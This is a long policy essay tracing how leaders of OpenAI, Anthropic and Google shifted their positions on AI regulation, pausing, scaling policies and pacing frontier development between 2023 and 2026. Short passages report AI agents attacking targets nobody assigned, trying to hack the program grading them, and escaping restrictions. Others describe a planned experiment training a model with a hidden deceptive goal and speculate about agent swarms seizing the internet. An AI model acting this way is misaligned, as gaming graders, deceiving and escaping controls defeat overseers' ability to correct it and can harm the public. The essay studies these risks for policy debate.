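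Comparing companies is an easier problem. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base model, roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two could be compared because Microsoft splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test material, a situation he called a special case. He suggested that companies with different methods agree on new test data and report bits per byte, a score that does not depend on how a model splits text. Test data is a separate difficulty because OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, uses a fixed sample of its own code that outsiders cannot inspect. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz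 doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted to having little test data.

Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, called perplexity a natural basis for limits and said she hoped other companies would publish their scores. A measure that captures only part of progress can still help if that part is the one speeding up, and Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's basic training had begun to improve again with GPT-5.3.

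Perplexity fits OpenAI's second principle better than its first. A regulator could set a threshold score and require safeguards at that point. But the score does not compare a model with people, so no one can use it to judge when AI has become too capable relative to them. OpenAI proposed no other measure for that purpose. PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

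The November proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits. In 2023 Altman had named a federal agency that could withdraw a licence, and in September 2026 Pachocki had named auditors, governments and international bodies. Altman and Brockman wrote only that developers would set standards together and that society would decide how far superintelligence should go. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. In 2023 they had argued that stopping superintelligence would require a global surveillance regime and might still fail. They have not explained what OpenAI would do if it kept its promise and a competitor went ahead.

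## Anthropic, steady warnings and revised commitments

OpenAI's leaders asked for licences, warned against them, and then asked for binding rules again. Anthropic's leaders kept warning about AI throughout, even in 2025, when the US government was least receptive. Since 2023 they have held that powerful AI is dangerous, but that a company that takes the danger seriously should still be among the first to build it. They have, however, changed the laws they ask for and their promises about their own conduct, and in February 2026 they weakened the best known of those promises.

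### Reasons to build, 2023

In March 2023 Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety*, its fullest early account of the dangers of AI. The company thought AI might transform society within a decade and admitted that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably. It planned for three cases. Making AI safe might be fairly easy, with existing training methods nearly enough. It might take a large scientific effort. Or it might be impossible, in which case Anthropic would collect the evidence and sound the alarm so that governments could stop anyone from building dangerous systems.

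Researchers need powerful models to find out which case holds, and the founders gave this as a main reason for training them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, was planning in July 2023. He would give a version of Claude a goal its users knew about and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply standard training with human feedback and see whether the deception survived. The experiment requires a model capable of deception. This reasoning also favors keeping up with rivals, since a finding about last year's models may not hold for this year's.

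Amodei described the danger to Congress more bluntly than Altman had. On 25 July 2023 he warned the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. He compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, and said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government experts.

Two months later Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example of the safety frameworks that 16 companies would promise at Seoul. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for those safeguards. Amodei explained the reasoning at Bletchley Park that November. He said developers can predict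 that more computing power will make a model better overall, but they can't predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear, so they have to keep testing. He called such policies a prototype for regulation and said they could not replace it.

### Leading with benefits, 2024

In October 2024, a few weeks after Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He too wrote mostly about benefits, and thought AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. But he first explained that he had avoided the subject because he thought he could achieve more by talking about risks. Market forces, he argued, would deliver most of the benefits whatever he said, while the risks depended on people's choices. He also thought AI companies sounded like propagandists when they described a wonderful future, and he disliked grandiose and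 science-fiction language.

He wrote the essay anyway because he believed people underestimated the benefits as badly as the risks, and that they needed hope as well as fear. He saw the risks as the only obstacle to a very good future, so describing that future also explained the purpose of his warnings. The essay is therefore weak evidence that he had grown less worried.

Amodei's policy requests became more modest. He wrote two public letters about SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed, first asking for changes and then judging that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He later explained his mixed feelings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic had learned from its own scaling policy that a fixed list of requirements could use up 95% of the compliance effort on things that hardly mattered and still miss some of the biggest risks, and a law is much harder to rewrite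 than a company policy. Anthropic therefore settled on transparency rules, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Amodei presents this as the sensible position for 2023 and 2024, but leaves out that he had asked the Senate for compulsory pre-release tests in July 2023.

### Out of step in 2025

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety, Amodei issued a statement calling the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI to resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and thought governments were moving too slowly for that. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, on security risks, including loss of control, and on economic upheaval. Vance would have agreed with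 the first, but Amodei thought that goal made safety more urgent.

Dario Amodei spoke up more often as 2025 went on. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems became more powerful. By then he had predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He had also called for controls on chip exports to China, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly rebuked him for it.

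In June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years in a New York Times opinion article. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wanted a federal standard instead, requiring developers of powerful models to publish how they tested for national security and other risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something similar voluntarily, but he argued that their incentive to be open might weaken as their models improved. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quotes his reason for urgency, which was that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years.

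This request fell far short of the tests Amodei had wanted in 2023, but it still put him at odds with the administration and with Altman, who had told the Senate a month earlier that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay describing AI as something grown more than made, which its makers do not fully understand. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused him of fear-mongering. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the quarrel was a philosophical disagreement about the nature of the technology.

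### Danger and rivalry in one argument

Amodei's case for beating China and his case for caution both start from the forecast that AI could soon become as capable as a country of geniuses. He argues that whoever has such AI first will have an enormous military and economic advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that authoritarian governments could use AI to make repression permanent. He concludes that democracies have to lead and should deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

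In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also argued that export controls would give democracies a lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. Altman had argued in 2024 for a lead over authoritarian states but had not said when to use it up. In September 2026, Amodei said it was time to start using the lead.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the rest of Amodei's argument. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, and he also treats it as a weapon that would give its owner decisive power. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country powerful. He also asks what a lead consists of, how a small advantage in models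 would turn into military domination, and how China would react to that prospect.

Amodei's earlier writing strengthens this objection. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he suggested that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help build better AI systems. The following year, he wanted a speed limit on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. A country that limits it gives up part of what he had suggested might make the lead last.

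Others object that Anthropic's presence at the front makes everyone go faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its competitors copy its practices to win staff and customers. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals are then drawn into both races, towards superintelligence and towards better safety practices. That is a poor exchange if, as he believes, the best practices are still far from adequate. The two disagree mainly about how hard safety is. More careful companies help if careful engineering can make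 the risks very small, as Amodei holds, but otherwise each additional strong competitor mostly brings the danger closer.

### A weaker promise and a refusal, early 2026

Most of Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the dangers of AI. It covers AI systems that act against their makers, terrorists with biological weapons, governments that use AI to seize power, and mass unemployment. Amodei doubted whether society was mature enough for what he called "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Quartz). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

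Amodei also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable, thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way, and demanding extreme measures without evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was presenting himself as the sensible middle between two camps when the two were not equally mistaken. Eight months later, Amodei complained that Anthropic had been accused of doomerism for supporting regulation.

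On 24 February Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a third version, built around published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. The old policy had promised a pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping alone while others raced ahead would not help anyone.

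This fits Amodei's theory of the lead, because a company without a lead has none to give up. But it removes much of the promise's value. The temptation to skip safeguards is strongest when competition is closest, and the new text no longer requires Anthropic to stop then. It also leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has a lead. The revision shows that Anthropic no longer thought it could accept the consequences of making an unconditional promise by itself. It does not show that the company had become less worried, since its chief executive had published 20,000 words about his worries a month before.

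In the same week, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Amodei supported military use in general, but thought that such surveillance was incompatible with democracy and that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court. It had weakened a commitment in its scaling policy because keeping it might help competitors, but it kept the military restrictions even though that meant losing business from the government, potentially its largest customer. The scaling policy mainly concerned what a model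 might be able to do, while the military restrictions concerned misuse by a government.

### From disclosure to permission, June 2026

In June the Anthropic Institute, which researches AI's effects for the company, published internal data on recursive self-improvement in *When AI Builds Itself*. Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May. According to the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic also offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The newsletter's article, *Same Song, New Ticker*, called this a pledge that the company would never have to keep.

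Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out on 10 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wrote that transparency laws had felt like all that was possible, but that the evidence had now changed. His main example was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. He thought its ability to find security flaws could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow, and perhaps soon after, AI systems that act against human wishes.

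Amodei wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Above a threshold of computing power, a qualified outside body would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The tester could be an agency or one of several private organisations licensed and inspected by the government. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which was reasonable given that the government had punished Anthropic in February. He thought stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it was too early to write them.

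Amodei had made the same comparison with aircraft before the Senate in 2023, so his apparent escalation was partly a return to his first position. His support for a power to block releases brought him close to the licensing that Altman had proposed in 2023 and abandoned in 2025.

### Pacing the frontier, September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a new request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that developers had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable so that safety work could keep up. Pacing meant taking longer over each step without stopping. He was concerned that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, which attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded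 them. He thought that in six to twelve months a more capable but equally badly aligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

He explained that he had rejected a pause in 2023 because of the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models could barely act in the world or deceive anyone then, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from the models about what goes wrong, and extra time had become useful. This explanation is consistent with the reasoning behind Hubinger's experiment and does not look like an excuse invented afterwards. But it depends on warnings arriving early enough to act on, which nobody could have known in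 2023.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
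3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise that Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. The article gives credit for this but notes that letting others watch does not slow anything down. Every measure that would do so depended on others. Competitors might need an exemption from US antitrust law before they could discuss limits. Amodei compared a global limit on self-improvement to the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles and placed it at the edge of what was possible.

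Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) summarises the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. For that reason he also wanted to stop chip smuggling and distillation, which is training a model on a rival's answers, when done without permission. He hoped that slowing down might add a year or two before models reached critical levels. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the American lead at about six or seven months. If that estimate is right, the lead would cover little more than half of even a one-year delay.

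ChinaTalk's analysis also suggests that an American slowdown would shrink the gap with China by less than the length of the delay. Chinese laboratories learn a great deal by distilling American models and copying methods that already work, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without that help. When American developers slow down, Chinese laboratories have less to follow, so they slow down too. These are estimates about companies that publish little, but if they hold, Amodei overstated how much of its lead the United States would lose, and it could go slower than he proposed without an agreement. China's response was discouraging for the third step. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which read the proposal as an attempt to preserve American monopoly. Beijing has grounds for that reading,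 because the plan depends on denying China chips.

### Five principles for Congress

Amodei published the sequel on 30 November 2026, a few hours before OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. He still thought that stopping or pausing was infeasible and undesirable, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he wanted in law for developers at or near the frontier:

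1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before general release. They disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved outside body examines the models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release through a defined procedure.
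3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts receive access close to that of employees.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After a large gain in capability, a developer waits about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. Regulators can extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Authorities can halt the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level without matching safeguards.

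Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. The June proposal had concerned release, while the November one covers training and use inside the company, where recursive self-improvement would happen. The fifth principle also resembles Anthropic's original scaling policy, except that the government would enforce it. In February, Anthropic had decided that it could not promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and it was now asking for a law that would stop all the companies on equal terms.

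The waiting period interrupts a loop in which each new model helps researchers build a better one sooner. If each model must wait before it can contribute, the wait limits how many times the loop can repeat in a year, even if training took no time. A 90-day wait allows at most four cycles, and a 60-day wait allows six. Researchers would also have time to study a model before relying on it. They could still use the previous model to speed up their work in the meantime, so the rule limits further compounding but leaves existing acceleration in place.

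Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as a trial. That allows 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, far more than any developer completes, so the rule has little effect at present and would matter only if self-improvement became extremely fast. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Safety and security research is exempt. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work, and much of that work can also advance AI capabilities, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

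Some critics wanted a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill against AI too powerful for people to control. The article still describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and clearer in its limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

### The delay

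Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and said he would extend the delay if he was still dissatisfied in January. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted they would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

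He insisted that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of conviction than OpenAI's September pause, which followed an agent's escape from its restrictions. But Anthropic had also had recent incidents. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that description Anthropic did not have a commanding lead, and the February policy did not oblige it to wait.

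Outsiders can't confirm the delay because they never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also gives the best reason to believe that the schedule changed. Anthropic had told investors in a share prospectus filed on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

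Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But it did pause the general release of further frontier models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The restraint that set it back most may have come earlier in the year, when it held back Mythos from February to June. In October Amodei wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

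### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, between the two essays, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had invited the nonprofit in and, from mid-August to late October, gave it internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR also interviewed staff. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen as much in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

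METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI had caused it by helping with the research. Chan and Huamani list METR's reservations in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The doubling might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not for the messier work that makes up much of research. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the estimate, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more precise figures.

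The report shows how much Anthropic had sped up by the time Amodei asked for a slower pace. It does not show that the company broke its word, because most of the year it covers came before his request, and he had written in September that progress had sped up drastically. A model that starts six weeks late but progresses at twice the former rate is still well ahead of where the old rate would have put it, so a six-week delay cannot bring Anthropic back to its 2025 pace.

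Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied the same day. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to measure. He stressed METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and accepted that the pace might increase further by default. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, but conceded that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed, including how it stood against its scaling policy.

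## Google and Google DeepMind, two voices in one company

At Google, different people write the warnings and decide when the next model starts training, whereas at Anthropic one person does both. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, has warned that AI systems may deceive people and that competition leaves too little time for care. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has talked mainly about benefits and about keeping Google at the forefront. Hassabis and his colleagues Shane Legg and Lila Ibrahim signed the extinction statement, but Pichai was not among its prominent signatories.

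Pichai and Hassabis use much of the same vocabulary. In 2023 both signed a company text with James Manyika, Jeff Dean and colleagues that promised to deliver AI "boldly and responsibly", a phrase Google's leaders still use. In November 2024, Hassabis and Manyika wrote in Fortune that the world might be on the threshold of a golden age of discovery. Three months later Pichai promised a golden age of innovation. The two men see different obstacles to it.

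### Pichai on the risk of missing out

In January 2020 Pichai argued in the Financial Times that AI needs regulation. He still supported some regulation when he spoke at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, but by then it was a small part of his case for adopting AI quickly. The speech, *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), began with how the late arrival of technology had affected him as a child in Chennai. His family waited five years for a telephone, and before it came he sometimes made a four-hour round trip to collect his mother's blood test results, only to hear that they were not ready.

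He then argued that AI would be a bigger shift than the personal computer or the mobile phone, because every sector can use it and it was getting cheaper so quickly. The price developers paid to process a million tokens had fallen from four dollars to 13 cents in 18 months. He gave many examples of how people already used it. More than 2.5 million researchers had used AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Google's flood forecasts gave communities in over 100 countries up to a week's warning.

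Pichai said such benefits would depend on countries having firms that build AI, firms that use it, data centres and a trained workforce. Companies would also have to act boldly and responsibly, and he named the risks he had in mind: factual errors, misuse such as deepfakes, the effect on jobs, the demand for energy, and a widening gap between people with and without access. He asked governments to deal with risks without holding back progress, to fill gaps in existing law before writing new laws wholesale, and to agree on rules across borders. He then said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". He argued that every generation fears new technology will harm the next one, and is almost always wrong. As an example, he said he had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and disliked watching his children learn it with smartphones, but they turned out fine.

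Pichai's argument is strongest where delay does measurable harm. A village that gets no flood warning loses something definite, and talk of distant catastrophe can hide that loss. His comparison between generations is weaker. The good record of earlier technologies tells us about AI only if AI resembles them, and Pichai had just argued that it would change more than any of them. People also did not have to worry that earlier technologies, such as the telephone, would resist correction. He ranked missing out above a list that left out loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks. A person could accept every benefit he described and still sign the extinction statement, as Hassabis had. Hassabis was in the hall, and Pichai asked the audience to applaud his Nobel Prize.

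Pichai had delivered much the same message before Paris. In *UN Summit of the Future*, his speech at the United Nations in September 2024, two months before the US election, he described a "once-in-a-generation opportunity". Google also used the line about missing out in *Seizing the AI opportunity in Europe*, a post on its policy blog. Pichai's Paris speech fit the mood of the summit, though. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) grouped it with that of Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, as part of a consistent message that the opportunities now far outweighed the threats.

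### The rewritten AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, six days before the speech, Google published a new version of its AI Principles, which date from 2018. The older version, preserved in Design Principles FTW's *Google AI Principles* (2024), included a promise to establish "specific application areas we will not pursue", among them weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version does not include this list.

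Manyika and Hassabis (2025) announced the revised principles in *Responsible AI* and gave three reasons for the change. First, AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology and was becoming as widespread as mobile phones. Second, the G7 group of rich democracies and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks, so companies could increasingly look to common standards. Third, countries were competing to lead in AI in a more complicated world. Manyika and Hassabis believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

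Google's *Responsible AI* doesn't mention weapons, surveillance or the deleted list, so a reader would have to compare the two versions of the principles to notice what had gone. In it, Google promised that its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it would assess case by case whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. Under Google's older principles, reprinted in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), staff already had to consider likely benefits before going ahead, but some uses were ruled out whatever the benefit. The new version dropped those prohibitions. An employee or a journalist can check whether a company has built a forbidden product, but companies weigh benefits against risks in meetings that outsiders don't attend.

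The reasons support only part of the change. If democracies need AI to defend themselves, an American company has grounds to help a democratic army, and a ban on weapons gets in the way. The same premise does much less to justify surveillance, because democracies accuse their rivals of abusive surveillance. Google could reply that its general promise on human rights still rules out such abuse. But then it could have kept the specific promise and given up only the freedom to judge each case itself. A year later, Google (2026) explained the revision more blandly, as a reflection of its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

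In April 2026, two months after Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, Google made a deal that allows the military to use its technology. Several employees said publicly they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Because of the 2025 revision, Google did not have to reconcile the deal with a published list of forbidden uses, though the revision does not prove that Google was already planning such a contract.

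The post announcing the new principles also introduced an update to Google's safety framework, which now covered the danger of an autonomous system "deliberately undermining human control". Hassabis thus signed a post that loosened Google's limits on what customers might do with AI and described closer attention to what AI might do on its own. On a single scale of concern about risk, these changes would cancel out.

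### Hassabis's warnings and his watchdog

Hassabis spoke more urgently in 2026. In a conversation published that June by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said the technology was arriving in the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and that states were competing too. He worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation nimble enough to keep up.

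Hassabis set out his remedy on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He expected AGI within a few years and thought its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He was confident that researchers could solve the technical problems, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He thought they lacked both because commercial and geopolitical competition was pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. Cyberattacks were already a problem, and he thought nuclear and biological dangers might follow. The next danger he listed was losing control of systems that act independently and improve themselves. Pichai had argued that the opportunity was so large that hesitating was dangerous, but Hassabis, who thinks it at least as large, argued that its size and experts' uncertainty called for care.

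He proposed that the United States set up a standards body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision and with the industry's money. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates it regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not outsiders can download it.
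2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for attempts to get round safeguards, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US market.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

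Hassabis wanted developers to help write such tests at first, but he wanted the body to eventually build its own tests that developers had never seen. Otherwise, a developer could tune a model to do well on familiar questions without making it safer. He also wanted models to produce reasoning that people can read, so that testers could see how a model reached its answer.

Other parts of the plan are looser. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer in a hurry could offer less time. The tests come before release, so they would not catch a model that its makers were using internally to build a successor, which was the case that most worried Amodei. Hassabis did not say how anyone would decide that a slowdown was necessary. The testing body would also depend on the industry's money, so companies could shape the rules that should restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Hassabis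 told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, which would help, though the industry would still pay the testers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that Amodei, unlike Hassabis, wanted a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start.

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials before publishing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year, because he expected today's cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, to reach open-source models within 18 months. He also had a more practical reason, because in June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. The company needed two and a half weeks to negotiate their release,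 and Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Some of the plan's support may come from developers that fear such orders and would gain from predictable rules even if they thought the danger small. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers, along with Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg.

It is less clear whether Hassabis was speaking for Google. He signed the essay as chief executive of Google DeepMind but published it in his personal newsletter, and Axios described it as a "personal manifesto". Two months later he called it "our proposal" on X.

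### A new job, and support for pacing

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini and reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis explained the move in messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to influence how AGI turns out. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and also shape the future of AGI, and that the new arrangement would let it do both. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, also attributed the reshuffle to more ordinary causes, noting that it followed model delays and a string of prominent departures.

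Pichai's memo is consistent with two explanations of the split. Hassabis may have won the freedom to press for caution from a senior position. Or Google may have found it convenient to let him warn about risk while someone else competes, since his warnings earn trust and no longer bind the people who build the models. The messages don't show which explanation is right, and Hassabis told staff that Google had everything it needed to lead and that he firmly believed it would.

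Hassabis backed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development on 12 September, the day it appeared. "The details need working through, but the direction is correct", he wrote in a post reproduced in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) counted him as one of four AI bosses who agreed within two days on going slower, but noted that, unlike Altman, he had not committed his company to admitting outside evaluators. Treating his support as Google's is also misleading, because he no longer controlled the schedule for Gemini. NDTV's *"Governments Should Listen"* (2026) still called him the laboratory's chief executive, which makes his support sound like an instruction to his engineers.

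Four days after Amodei's essay, Pichai, who did control the schedule, was promoting Google's work on health, weather and education, according to The Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant's AI efforts*. In an accompanying blog post, Google acknowledged that society would have to address AI's risks and warned against "missed use", its term for failing to apply AI where it would help. This repeated the Paris argument while Pichai's rivals were discussing a slowdown.

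In October Pichai told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that Google was committed to the frontier and would not "do it any other way". Its cloud business was giving up revenue to give researchers the computing power. He also said Google had taken longer than usual over its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to test it safely and deploy it carefully. Being cautious about one release is compatible with going as fast as possible on the next.

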